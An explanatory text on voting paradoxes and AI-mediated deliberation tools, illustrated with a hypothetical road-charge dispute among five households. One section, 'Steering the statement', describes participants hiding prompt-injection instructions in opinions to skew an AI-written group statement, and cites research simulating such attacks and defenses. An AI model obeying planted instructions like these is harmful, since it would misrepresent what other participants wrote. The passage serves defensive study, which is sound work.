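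Some philosophers reply that a rule should ignore preferences about other people's private lives. Others think Sen misdescribed rights by treating them as control over a collective ranking. An advisor doesn't have to settle that argument, but when a survey finds unanimous support for something, the advisor should check whether people were answering about their own lives or someone else's.

People can also agree for incompatible reasons, as the five households did when they all asked for a "fair" charge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes two men who want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. Their unanimous support is poor evidence that the duel will be good for both of them.

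### Calling every dispute a tie

Arrow's second condition requires that if X ties with Y and Y ties with Z, then X ties with Z. Sen found that dropping this requirement makes it possible to meet all the others. His rule, called the Pareto extension rule, ranks one option above another only if everyone prefers it, and otherwise treats the two as equally good.

In the road charge example, no option is better than another for all five households, so all four tie under the rule. But these ties don't mean that the options are equally good. Suppose engineers found a cheaper version of Z that left every household $10 better off than the old one. The new version would rank above the old, but X would still tie with both. If X were as good as each of them, the two versions would have to be as good as each other, yet the new one is better for every household.

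The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that every rule of this kind has a more serious problem. In his proof, published as *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* (Gibbard, 2014), some group of people gets its way whenever its members agree, and the result is a tie whenever they don't. Each member therefore has a veto. Gibbard called this a "liberum veto oligarchy", after the right of any member of the old Polish parliament to block its decisions. Under the Pareto extension rule, the group is everyone, so E alone can prevent the rule from ranking Y above X, however much A and B would gain. (The proportional veto core, which comes up in the next section, instead gives groups blocking power in proportion to their size.)

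An advisor that removes only the options that are worse for everyone and lists the rest is in effect using Sen's rule. The advantage is that the advisor doesn't decide whose loss should count for less. But the council can't adopt all four options, and the list gives it no reason to choose one. If the council then does nothing, the status quo stays in place by default. The advisor should at least not describe the options as equally good when it means only that the households disagree about them.

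### Voting on the reasons

A council could vote on the reasons for a decision instead of the decision itself, but that can create another contradiction. Suppose three councillors, Lund, Moss and Nair, agree that the city should adopt X if and only if it would cut traffic by a tenth and such a cut would justify the losses to A and B.

| Councillor | Would X cut traffic by a tenth? | Would that justify the losses? | Adopt X? |
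|---|---|---|---|
| Lund | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moss | Yes | No | No |
| Nair | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each reason for adopting X, but a majority opposes adopting it. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The idea grew out of 1980s work by the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager on courts where several judges decide a case together.

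An AI system that summarizes a consultation one question at a time could easily make this mistake. It might correctly report that most councillors think X would work and that most think the benefits would justify the losses. A reader would probably infer that most councillors support X, but two of the three don't.

Theorists disagree about which vote should prevail. Voting on the reasons gives the council a decision it can explain, while voting on the conclusion respects each councillor's overall judgment. In this case, though, it would be more useful to first test whether X would cut traffic by a tenth, which is a factual question. If a trial convinced everyone that it would, Nair would switch sides and X would pass by 2 to 1. If the trial convinced everyone that it wouldn't, all three would reject X. An advisor could tell the council that its decision depends on the traffic forecast only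 if it had kept each councillor's answers together, because the totals alone don't show this.

### Ways around the theorem

Most attempts to get around Arrow's theorem give up one of his conditions or use more information than rankings contain. Voting rules most often break the fourth condition. Under the Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century, each voter gives the most points to their first choice, one fewer to their second, and so on down to zero. With the three designs on the ballot, Y wins with 6 points, while X gets 5 and Z gets 4. If the council adds "no charge" to the ballot, X and Y tie at 8, even though no voter has changed how they rank X against Y.

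The Borda count also rewards false answers. With four options on the ballot, C could break the tie in favor of X, which it prefers to Y, by falsely ranking X first. Borda reportedly replied that his scheme was for honest people. Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite later proved that under any voting rule that always picks exactly one winner, if three or more options can win, either one person dictates the result or someone will sometimes do better by misreporting their ranking. In practice, voters often don't know enough about other people's votes to take advantage of this.

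People can also grade the options instead of ranking them. The city could then choose the design with the best median grade, which is the middle of its five grades when they are listed in order. This method meets all of Arrow's conditions, in versions that apply to grades, and the mathematicians Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed a more refined voting method from the same idea. Grading works only if people mean roughly the same thing by each grade. If the households graded designs by dollars gained, X would have the best median, $50, with Z next at $40. If they graded by the gain as a share of income, Z would have the best median, 0.13 percent, with X next at 0.125 percent.

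Sen thought the best way to avoid Arrow's result was to compare how well off people are. Even a rough judgment that A is worse off than E can be enough, but measuring how strongly each person feels isn't enough if nobody can compare those feelings between people. The welfare sums in the previous section avoid the result by making such comparisons, which require the value judgments that a vote seemed to make unnecessary.

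### How often cycles happen

Cycles would matter less if they were rare. If three people rank three options at random, without ties, the chance of a cycle is about 6 percent (12 of the 216 possible combinations). The chance rises with more voters and options. But real preferences aren't random, and several studies have found few cycles in practice.

That is more reassuring about elections than about a road charge. Sen notes that majority rule tends to be "thoroughly inconsistent" when people are dividing something and each wants the largest share. If three people vote on how to split a cake, two of them can always gain by taking some of the third person's slice, and the third can then offer one of them a better deal. Much of the dispute over the road charge is also about who pays, although the charge isn't purely a division of a fixed sum.

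Some arrangements of preferences rule out cycles. Suppose the options lie along a line, such as tax rates from low to high, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favorite in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with an odd number of voters, the favorite of the voter in the middle then beats every other option.

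The households' preferences don't fit any such line, because each of the three designs is somebody's last choice, and people with single-peaked preferences never put the middle option last. A small change might make them fit. Suppose D and E came to see the dispute as being about how much the charge should help poor households. From least help to most, the designs would be X, which costs A $200, then Z, then Y. If D and E wanted as little help as possible, they would rank X first, Z second and Y last, and Z would then beat X, Y and no charge by 3 to 2 each. D and E would have to rank Z above Y even though Z costs them slightly more.

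### Agreeing on what the dispute is about

Discussion might bring about this kind of change without persuading anyone to drop their favorite. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) tested this idea in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, using nine Deliberative Polls. Organizers of these polls interview a random sample of the public and invite them to spend a weekend discussing an issue in small groups and questioning experts. Participants then answer the interview questions again. The polls covered 13 issues, including electricity supply in Texas, an airport in New Haven and whether Australia should become a republic.

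For each issue, the team found the line that fitted the most people and calculated the share of participants whose rankings were single-peaked along it.

| How much attention the issue had already received | Number of issues | Average share before | Average share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 7 | 49% | 63% |
| Some | 3 | 31% | 42% |
| A lot | 3 | 75% | 74% |

Across all 13 issues, the share rose by an average of 10 percentage points. On the ten issues where the team could measure knowledge, it rose by about 15 points among participants who knew the most at the end and by about 5 among the rest. This suggests that people were learning about the issues as well as copying politicians they liked. Agreement on the best option increased on only four of the 13 issues, so people weren't simply coming to agree.

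The political theorists John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer call this kind of broader agreement meta-consensus. People may accept that their opponents' values are legitimate, that the disputed factual claims are credible, or that the choice lies between certain options, and still disagree about what to do. An advisor can more realistically aim for this than for consensus on a design. If the households agree that their dispute is about how much the charge should help the poor, the council at least knows what it has to decide.

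The polls are weaker evidence that discussion prevents cycles. On every issue, one option already beat or tied with all the others before the discussion, so the polls didn't test whether discussion can produce a winner where there was none. The effect also disappeared on the issues that had already received the most attention, and a road charge would probably be one of those.

The polls also show that a majority's choice can depend on when the poll is taken. The winning option changed on eight of the 13 issues. Before the Australian event, participants favored a republic with a directly elected president, and afterwards they favored one with a president appointed by parliament. List and colleagues found that a comparison group that didn't attend still favored direct election in its later answers.

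### Reporting a vote or a poll

Reasonable rules give several different answers for the same five households, so an advisor that reports a result should name the rule that produced it.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Count first choices | X 2, Y 2, Z 1 |
| Drop the design in last place and transfer its vote | X 3, Y 2 |
| Count who prefers each design to no charge | X 3, Z 3, Y 2 |
| Borda count of the three designs | Y 6, X 5, Z 4 |
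| Compare the designs in pairs | A cycle with no winner |

A campaigner for any of the three designs could quote a line from this table. For example, it is true of both X and Z that sixty percent of households support them. Rules such as the Schulze rule can produce a winner from many cycles, but someone still has to decide to use them.

First choices can be especially misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which 34 percent of voters rank one option first. The other 66 percent rank it last and split their first choices evenly between two alternatives. That option wins if only first choices count, but loses to either alternative in a direct vote.

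The advisor should also give the margin and say how easily the result could change. X beats Y by one vote, so a single household could reverse the result. In a poll of 1,000 randomly chosen residents, sampling error alone is about three percentage points in either direction, so a 51 to 49 split doesn't show which side most residents favor. If several comparisons are that close, the poll may show a cycle that doesn't exist among all residents, or miss one that does.

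Finally, the advisor should recalculate the result under at least one other reasonable rule and tell the council if the winner changes. For the road charge, it could write: "Three of the five households prefer X to Y, four prefer Y to Z, and three prefer Z to X, so every design loses a majority vote to one of the others." Most polls ask only for a first choice or a yes or no, which isn't enough for this check. If the city hasn't run its poll yet, the advisor should suggest asking residents to rank all the options, including no charge.

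## Seeking common ground with deliberation tools

A vote can show that three households in five prefer X to Y, but not why, and it can't produce a proposal that wasn't on the ballot. With deliberation tools, people write down their opinions, and an AI system reads them and drafts one or more group statements. If the five households endorsed a statement about the road charge, the council might learn more from it than from a poll. But they might endorse it only because it was vague enough for each of them to read it differently.

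### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known tool of this kind is the Habermas Machine. Researchers at Google DeepMind built it and named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who wrote about how people reach agreement by reasoning together. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes how the tool handles a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A group usually has five members, who never talk to each other directly.

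1. Each person privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each person would rank the 16 candidates, based on that person's opinion.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings using the Schulze method, a voting rule, and keeps the winner. It repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners.
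5. The participants rank these winners themselves, and another Schulze vote picks one.
6. Each person privately writes a critique of the chosen statement.
7. The system uses the critiques to write revised statements, and the participants rank those too.
8. Everyone chooses between the best first draft and the best revision.

The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question. The researchers trained the two models on data from 2,473 people in earlier rounds. The first learned from statements participants rated highly, and the second from how they ranked statements.

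The Schulze method compares the candidates in pairs, and a candidate that beats every other one wins. If a cycle leaves no such candidate, the method compares chains of victories, in which one candidate beats a second, which beats a third, and so on. A chain's strength is the smallest number of votes for the winning side in any of its victories. One candidate ranks above another if the strongest chain from the first to the second is stronger than the strongest chain back.

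In the road charge example, Y ranks above Z because it beats Z with four votes, while the strongest chain from Z back to Y, through X, has a strength of only three. For every other pair, the strongest chains have a strength of three in both directions, so the method eliminates only Z and leaves X, Y and no charge tied for first place.

Tessler and colleagues chose a rule that stops nearly identical statements from splitting the vote, which is useful because a language model often writes the same thing several times in slightly different words.

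### What the 2024 experiments found

The experiments were run in 2023 with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom, using models that are now several generations old. In one, the team recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as its mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for writing statements that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56 percent of the time.

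This comparison covered only first drafts, and none of the human mediators were professionals. A separate panel of 155 people rated the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human mediators'. But the panel's ratings showed no statistical difference in whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority view. Those two qualities matter most for identifying who would lose from a policy.

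The critiques helped. Across three groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the first draft 64 to 68 percent of the time. They might have preferred it simply because it came later, so the team ran another experiment in which some of the later statements did not incorporate the critiques. Participants still ranked the ones that did higher.

The discussions also left groups less divided. The team measured this by subtracting the minority's share of the group from the majority's, so a 4 to 1 split would score 60 points. Across 349 groups with 1,692 people, the score rose by an average of about 8 points. In a group of five, one person moving from the minority to the majority raises the score by 40 points, so the average change is equivalent to one person switching sides in every five discussions. In the first of the three sets of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from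 22.8 to 38.6 percent.

Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and their groups became no less divided. Mediation in general may explain part of the effect, though, since participants' views seemed to converge similarly in discussions where the human mediator's statement won.

The team used a language model to place every opinion and statement on a scale from "no" to "yes", then estimated how much the minority's opinions contributed to each statement's position. Minorities made up 29 percent of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first drafts and 0.36 in the revisions. People's views still moved toward the majority more often than away from it, with the majority growing in 29 to 32 percent of discussions and the minority in 20 to 26 percent.

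These weights are averages, so they don't guarantee anything to the minority in a particular group. They also measure only how far a statement leans toward yes or no. If A opposes X because of the cost and B opposes it because the cameras would record every journey, a statement that left out B's reason could still have the right position on the scale.

Finally, the team held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. The participants discussed nine questions in small groups over three weeks. On five of the questions, views across the groups tended to shift in the same direction. Support for reducing the prison population, for example, rose from 60 to 75 percent. Views on Brexit didn't change.

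The assembly had no expert testimony, and the machine doesn't check facts. If all five households wrongly believed that X would cost them nothing, the machine could write a group statement that repeats their mistake.

The experiments are good evidence that people will endorse AI-written statements on national issues. They are weaker evidence that people would endorse one about a local charge that would cost some participants $200 a year, because nobody in the experiments stood to lose money if the group reached the wrong conclusion.

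### Is agreement the right goal?

Several critics object that the machine treats agreement as success. *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) finds that its design overemphasizes agreement, keeps participation private and limits people to writing and rating opinions. Technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra warned in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the tool could become a "consensus machine". He worries that people who see AI as neutral will examine its statements less critically. He also notes that the experiments didn't measure whether participants came to trust or respect each other.

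Another critic, Volpe, thinks the machine is based on a misreading of Habermas. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) reports that Volpe argues Habermas thought some consensus had to exist already for the right kind of discussion to take place, and didn't want people to organize deliberation around reaching consensus.

Wichers, in *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, makes the broadest objection. If some values do conflict, as Isaiah Berlin argued, democracy has to keep disagreements open so that people who lose a decision can contest it later. Designers who build a system to produce agreement have already decided, before anyone takes part, that disagreements should be resolved. The participants didn't choose the topics either. A language model generated the questions, and the researchers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments.

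A group statement can describe a dispute, and people on both sides can endorse it as a fair description, so Wichers goes too far in writing that the machine treats disagreement as a failure of the process. But the machine selects for endorsement, so it doesn't particularly favor such a statement over a vague one. Suppose one candidate reads "traffic is too heavy and any charge should be fair", and another reads "traffic is too heavy, but we disagree about whether poorer drivers should pay". The second is more useful to the council, but the machine will choose the first if the households like it even slightly more.

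Some of the DeepMind researchers responded to concerns like these in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). They define common ground as whatever people accept for the purposes of a discussion, even if they don't personally believe it. On this definition, the output could take the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", and a vote or negotiation could then deal with Y. They report that participants usually felt they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

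They propose changes to each part of the system. A city could replace the Schulze voting rule with one that gives minorities more influence. An earlier version of the machine was tested with rules ranging from counting everyone equally to considering only the most dissatisfied person. As with the welfare sums, somebody has to choose the rule, but at least people can see which one the system uses.

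The predicted rankings need checking because the model may predict some people's preferences less accurately than others'. People who don't write in standard English are at particular risk. If the model gets someone's preferences wrong, the ranking counted as their vote doesn't reflect what they want. The paper suggests showing participants their predicted rankings so that they can correct them, and asking follow-up questions when a prediction is uncertain.

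The range of candidates matters too, because if all 16 favor some version of X, no voting rule can choose Y. The 2024 system only made sure not to suggest exactly the same statement twice. The paper recommends that the candidates reflect the range of opinion in the group, but acknowledges that this is hard to measure because a good compromise may not resemble anyone's original opinion.

In a larger group, such as a thousand people, a system that maximizes endorsement might produce short, bland statements. The paper suggests dividing them into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the results in two more stages. Participants could inspect the statements at every stage.

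This might make small minorities harder to see. If 30 of the 1,000 residents drive to night shifts and the city assigns seats at random, about 74 of the 100 tables will have no night-shift driver. A concern raised at only 26 tables could easily be lost when the system combines the results from all 100. The city could seat some of the night-shift drivers together, but only if it already knew they were a group worth hearing from.

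The paper doesn't test any of these proposals. It also leaves open whether people would take part in good faith if the result affected a real decision.

### Giving minorities a veto

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, object to the Schulze voting rule because a statement that beats every other candidate by a single vote wins, however much the minority dislikes it. In their example, a language model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult and everyone sees the neutral statements as interchangeable, Schulze selects the insult. The rule's protection against vote splitting makes this possible, because the 99 neutral statements count as little more than one. Minorities had a fair amount of influence on average in the 2024 experiments, but the rule doesn't guarantee it.

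Their remedy is the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. It gives every group of people the power to block options in proportion to the group's size. A group can block an option if there is a set of alternatives that all its members prefer to that option, and

share of people in the group + share of alternatives in the set > 100 percent.

For example, a group of 30 percent of the people can block a statement if they all prefer the same set of other statements to it, and that set makes up more than 70 percent of the list. The core consists of every statement that no group can block. If the list is finite, the core always contains at least one statement.

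People can find an option in the core by taking turns striking out the one they like least. With 16 statements as the options and five people, each person would strike out three, leaving one.

The rule's answer for the road charge changes each time the list of options grows. The last row adds the rotating mix of X, Y and Z described earlier, which left every household $28 to $94 better off.

| Options on the list | What each group can block | What remains |
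|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | A and B block X; D and E block Z | Y |
| X, Y, Z, no charge | A and B block X; C, D and E block Y; D and E block Z | No charge |
| X, Y, Z, no charge, mix | The same three vetoes; all five households block no charge | The mix |

In the second row, A and B make up 40 percent of the households, and both rank the other three options above X. Those three options are 75 percent of the list, so the total is 115 percent and A and B together can block X. Unlike under rules that give every individual a veto, no household can block an option alone, because its 20 percent plus 75 percent is only 95 percent.

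The second row also shows that blocking power can protect the status quo, which is a drawback. Like a vote, the rule doesn't account for how much anyone gains or loses. The third row shows how much the outcome depends on finding a good option to add. The mix beats the other four under this rule even though it is nobody's first choice.

The list of possible written statements is practically endless, so Chooi and colleagues replace the share of the list with the share of statements that a chosen source, such as a particular language model, would produce. In the insult example, a small minority can block the insult because they prefer almost everything else the model writes.

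The choice of source then matters. If the model wrote mostly statements in favor of X, opponents of X would struggle to agree on enough better alternatives to block one. Chooi and colleagues say that the source has to be broadly acceptable to voters.

They also prove that a city could get close to the core by sampling statements and people, and that the sample needed doesn't grow with the population. The method repeatedly picks a random person to strike out their least favorite remaining statement. But by their formula, a city would need about 10,800 statements, more than anyone could read, to be 95 percent sure that no group could exceed the 100 percent limit by more than 10 percentage points.

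### What the simulations show

Much smaller samples worked well in simulations. For each of six political topics, Chooi and colleagues had a language model play 100 invented American voters, based on written descriptions. The model wrote one statement from each voter's point of view and ranked all 100 statements for each voter. The voting rules picked a winner using only 20 voters and 20 statements. The team then measured how badly the winning statement violated the veto rule among all 100 voters, based on how far any group's total exceeded 100 percent.

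On abortion, a rule that chose from the core of the small sample exceeded the limit by an average of 0.1 percentage points. The Borda count exceeded it by 0.8 points and Schulze by 1.1. Counting only first choices exceeded it by 8.7 points, which was worse than choosing a statement at random. The order of the rules was the same on collections of real ranking data.

Schulze's average of 1.1 points is small, so a city that used it would usually get a statement close to the core. The main reason to use the veto rule is to protect minorities in the unusual groups where Schulze fails badly.

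The team also asked a language model to write a common-ground statement directly, as most officials with a chatbot would do. This worked reasonably well for a politically mixed group, but not when all the voters were conservatives. The table shows the average violation on abortion, in percentage points.

| How the statement was produced | Mixed voters | Conservative voters |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen from the core of the small sample | 0.1 | 0.1 |
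| Written by a model told only the topic | 1.0 | 27.8 |
| Written by a model shown 20 statements | 0.6 | 23.1 |
| Written by a model given descriptions of 20 voters | 0.3 | 10.7 |
| Picked at random | 6.1 | 17.5 |

The model did worse than a random choice with conservative voters, even after reading 20 of their statements. It probably wrote common ground for the general public instead. The gap was smaller on most other topics, but an advisor working with an unusual population, such as the drivers in one suburb, should let those people choose among several drafts instead of relying on the model's first draft.

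The main limitation is that a model generated the voters, their opinions and their rankings. Real people might disagree in ways the model doesn't reproduce, a problem discussed in the next section. A group of 100 is also small for a city. And because many statements may be in the core, the city would need another rule, such as the Borda count, to choose between them.

### Tools that return several positions

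Other tools report several positions, so no single statement has to fit everyone. On Polis, an online platform that Taiwan has used in its vTaiwan consultations, people submit short comments and vote on comments by others. Software groups participants who vote similarly and highlights comments that are popular in every group.

For the road charge, Polis might put A and B in one cluster, D and E in another, and C somewhere between them. The council would see two opposing camps, which a single statement could hide. But the most popular comment across all the clusters might still be "any charge should be fair". Wichers notes that divisive comments become less prominent, so a council that read only the highlighted comments could get the same false impression of consensus.

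Polis also depends on what people submit and what the organizers allow. *Toward building deliberative digital media* notes that many Polis consultations use human or AI moderators to screen comments. Chooi and colleagues point out that checking that a comment is popular in every cluster protects only the clusters the software has found. Night-shift drivers spread across several clusters would get no protection as a group.

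Another approach is generative social choice, which Sara Fish and colleagues introduced in 2023. A language model writes statements and predicts how much each person would agree with them, and an algorithm selects a set that represents the group proportionally. *Habermolt* (2026) calls this work the theoretical foundation for such tools. Each statement has to satisfy only part of the group, so it can be more specific than one that everyone must accept. The five households might get one statement favoring Y, one favoring X, and perhaps one favoring Z.

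The number of positions represented depends on the size of the set. If the city asked for five statements from 1,000 residents, strict proportionality would give one statement to every 200 people. The 30 night-shift drivers would be entitled to their own statement only if the set had at least 34. The advisor should therefore say how many statements it asked for and how many people each one represents.

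| Tool | What participants do | What the council gets | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | Write opinions and critiques, rank drafts | One statement | The statement is too vague to settle anything |
| Polis | Submit comments and vote on others | A map of clusters and a list of shared comments | The council reads only the shared comments |
| Generative social choice | Write opinions or answer survey questions | A small set of statements | The set has no room for small groups |

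Polis or a set of statements is the better starting point for a choice like the road charge, where the advisor already knows that interests conflict. The Habermas Machine would be more useful later, for drafting the details of a scheme once the council has decided who should pay. All these tools require people to read and write, and *Habermolt* observes that participants' limited attention is now the main obstacle to using them with more people.

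### Team Mirai's chatbot

A Japanese political party has used AI to find disagreement instead of resolving it. Wichers reports that before the 2026 election for Japan's lower house, Team Mirai ran a chatbot that explained the party's proposals and asked people what they cared about. The chatbot received more than 38,000 questions and collected over 6,000 suggestions.

Many voters wanted relief from rising prices, and other parties were promising to cut the consumption tax. But a significant minority doubted that a cut was wise, partly because the tax pays for social programs. Team Mirai decided to represent that minority. It won 11 seats with almost 7 percent of the vote, more than double its target.

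A tool that looked for common ground might have reported that voters were worried about prices, which was true but would have given the party no information about the tax. The chatbot only supplied the information, and Wichers thinks the process was democratic because the party had to choose which concerns to represent and defend its choice in an election.

The result doesn't show that the chatbot won the seats, since a new party opposing a popular tax cut might have attracted those voters anyway. People who chat with a party's software aren't a random sample of the public, so the 6,000 suggestions can show that a view exists but not how common it is. After the party released some of the chatbot's code, readers found a list of blocked terms that limited the chatbot's answers on some issues. Wichers couldn't establish whether the party knew about the blocked terms. The chatbot also ran on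 Anthropic's model Claude, which has restrictions of its own.

A city could copy the useful part of this by asking a chatbot to collect objections to each design and group them by reason. The city could then run a proper survey to measure how many people share each objection. It should publish any list of blocked topics before the consultation starts.

### Steering the statement

A participant can also try to manipulate a group statement through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions to the AI system in what looks like ordinary text. For example, E could submit an opinion about traffic that ends by telling the model to ignore objections to X. If the model followed this instruction, the other households would see a statement that favored X and might assume it reflected what the group had written.

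*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) simulated such attacks using data from a 2023 deliberation experiment in the United Kingdom. The attacks were designed to amplify some views, suppress others or redirect the consensus. How well they worked depended on how opinion in the group was divided and on the attacker's rhetorical strategy. The thesis also investigates a defense that combines software for detecting injected instructions, a more structured way of representing opinions, and extra training for the model.

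Blocking hidden instructions wouldn't stop people from exaggerating. E could claim to hate every design except X, hoping to pull the compromise toward X. Tessler and colleagues (2026) note that the Habermas Machine assumes people are sincere, and that some might learn to manipulate it after using it several times. Voting has the same problem, but it is easier to spot because anyone can recount the votes.

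An advisor can test each opinion's influence by removing the opinions one at a time and generating the statement again. Zaghouani proposes a version of this for tracing which contributions shaped each part of a text. If removing E's opinion changes the statement much more than removing anyone else's, a person should read that opinion. The advisor would need to repeat each test several times, because a language model's wording varies between runs even with identical input. A large change doesn't prove manipulation, since E may have made the best argument.

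The tool can also influence participants. *Toward building deliberative digital media* warns that showing them an AI-written consensus may amount to "leading the witness". In the 2024 experiments, groups that saw more statements leaning toward one side weren't significantly more likely to move that way, which offers some reassurance. But that finding covers only one system, whose designers were trying to be fair. Another system's operator might not try to be fair, so the city should let someone outside the project inspect the instructions given to the model.

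### Telling common ground from false consensus

Before reporting that residents agree on a statement, an advisor should check whether the statement still helps to choose between the options. It can do this by listing the options that the statement rules out.

| Statement | Options it rules out |
|---|---|
| Traffic is too heavy, and any charge should be fair | None |
| No household should lose more than $150 a year | X |
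| The city should adopt a charge that leaves the poorest household better off | X and no charge |

All five households might sign the first statement, but the council could adopt any of the four options and claim to be following it. The second statement rules out X, the first choice of D and E, so they have a reason to refuse. If they understood this and signed anyway, the council would have evidence that they could accept losing X. An advisor can therefore test an apparent consensus by making the statement more specific and seeing whether support holds.

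An easier test is to ask each person which option they think the statement supports. If A answers Y and E answers X, they have agreed only on the wording.

The advisor should also report who rejects the statement, because an average can hide their opposition. The Habermas Machine's participants rated statements on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". If four households chose "agree" (6) and A chose "strongly disagree" (1), the average would be 5, or "somewhat agree". A council that saw only the average would conclude that every household mildly supported the statement, when A, the poorest, firmly opposed it.

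Finding out what the statement left out requires going back to the original opinions. Zaghouani suggests software that compares each cluster of opinions with the closest passage in the statement and flags any cluster without a good match. The software would give extra weight to objections that participants marked as important. Every statement would also include a line naming the remaining conflicts, and participants could challenge any passage that misrepresented them. Nobody has yet tested this design as a whole.

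Software of this kind could still merge "fair to drivers" with "fair to the poor", so the participants are better judges of the draft. The city can send it to each of them and ask whether it includes their main point and, if not, what is missing. For the road charge, A might reply that the statement mentions fairness but not the $200.

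## Letting AI speak for the people affected

Asking A whether a draft statement includes their main point takes time, and if A works nights, they may never reply. Officials can now skip the wait by having an AI system speak for A. They can simulate residents, let residents send an AI representative, or have an AI system raise objections in a meeting where nobody else will. The results often read like a real consultation, so a council can easily treat them as one.

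### Simulated opinions

A simulated resident is usually a language model playing a persona, which is a short description such as "a driver on a low income who works nights". GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, uses personas to help public officers check government messages before citizens see them. *Before It Goes Public*, an article from the agency, describes a tool called Echo, which is meant to reveal possible blind spots in these messages. It gives the example of a British poster from January 2021 that urged people to stay at home. The poster showed women teaching, cleaning and looking after children, while the only man relaxed on a sofa. If a persona had objected to this portrayal, officials could have looked at the poster and judged the objection for themselves.

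Personas could not have reliably predicted how many people would complain. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) gave 640 Korean personas eight policy questions from national surveys. The share of personas choosing an answer differed from the share of real people in the same demographic group by an average of 29 percentage points. For example, every persona preferred more flexible work for parents to higher parental-leave pay, but only 61 percent of the people surveyed did. The personas were also no better than chance at predicting which groups would be more supportive. In 110 comparisons, such as older against younger people, they were right 49 times and wrong 51 times, with ten ties. These figures are for GPT-6-sol, released in 2026, but none of the six models tested was right in a majority of the comparisons.

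Research on Americans supports this. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a Pew Research Center report (Smith, 2026), found that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. Pew's companion piece, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), reports especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A city therefore can't correct a simulated poll by adjusting every figure by the same amount.

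For the road charge, a persona with A's income and car might oppose Y because charges usually hurt poorer drivers, even though Y would pay A $200 a year. A simulated poll could then show poor households rejecting the design that helps them most.

### Simulated groups that agree too much

In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) replayed 100 real group discussions with AI agents to test whether personas become more realistic when they discuss an issue with each other.

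The people had worked on a logic puzzle in an online chat. They saw four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and had to choose which ones to turn over to test a rule such as "every card with a vowel has an even number on the back". The right choice is the vowel and the odd number, but only 11 percent of participants began with it. Shao created one agent for each participant and gave it that person's answer from before the discussion. The agents could speak or stay silent, and they never saw the human conversation or the correct answer. Shao ran them on a DeepSeek model in both an ordinary chat mode and a reasoning mode.

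About a fifth of the people never posted a message, while the agents almost always did. For a fairer comparison, Shao looked at the 45 human groups in which everyone posted. Of those, 51.1 percent ended in full agreement, compared with 85.2 percent of the simulated groups in chat mode and 95.6 percent in reasoning mode.

Shao then replaced the puzzle's letters and numbers with the words "maple", "birch", "lantern" and "candle" so that the model couldn't just recall the famous answer. The agents still agreed, but mostly on wrong answers. The table covers all 100 groups.

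| Groups | Puzzle | Agreed on the right answer | Agreed on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Original | 11% | 13% |
| Chat mode | Original | 54% | 32% |
| Reasoning mode | Original | 84% | 12% |
| Chat mode | Disguised | 37% | 43% |
| Reasoning mode | Disguised | 25% | 74% |

The human row understates agreement somewhat, because it counts the last recorded answer of people who had stopped taking part. Based only on the answers people submitted, 52 percent of human groups agreed, and the gaps between people and agents were almost the same as in the 45 groups. That similarity is reassuring, because Shao chose the 45-group comparison only after seeing the results.

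Much of the agreement in reasoning mode arose without discussion. When Shao hid the agents' messages from one another on the original puzzle, 91 percent of reasoning-mode groups still ended with identical answers, apparently because copies of one model had solved the problem in the same way. In chat mode, hiding the messages reduced agreement from 87 to 31 percent, so those agents depended heavily on what the others wrote. Telling agents to defend their starting answers reduced agreement in both modes, but reminding them of those answers on every turn didn't reduce it further.

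This evidence is narrow because it comes from one logic puzzle and mainly one model, although a smaller model from another family also agreed more often than people did. Unlike the puzzle, a decision about a road charge has no correct answer, and Shao found the opposite pattern on a question of that kind. In a Japanese classroom, 20 people in five groups had discussed the ethics of using AI in hiring. People who had hunted for jobs started with different views from those who hadn't, and the discussion closed most of the gap. The gap closed by only about a third as much in simulations without repeated reminders of the starting opinions, and by about two thirds as much in simulations with them.

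These results make it unsafe to assume that real residents will always agree less than simulated ones. However, five groups and one run of each version are too few to show that simulations exaggerate disagreement on subjective questions.

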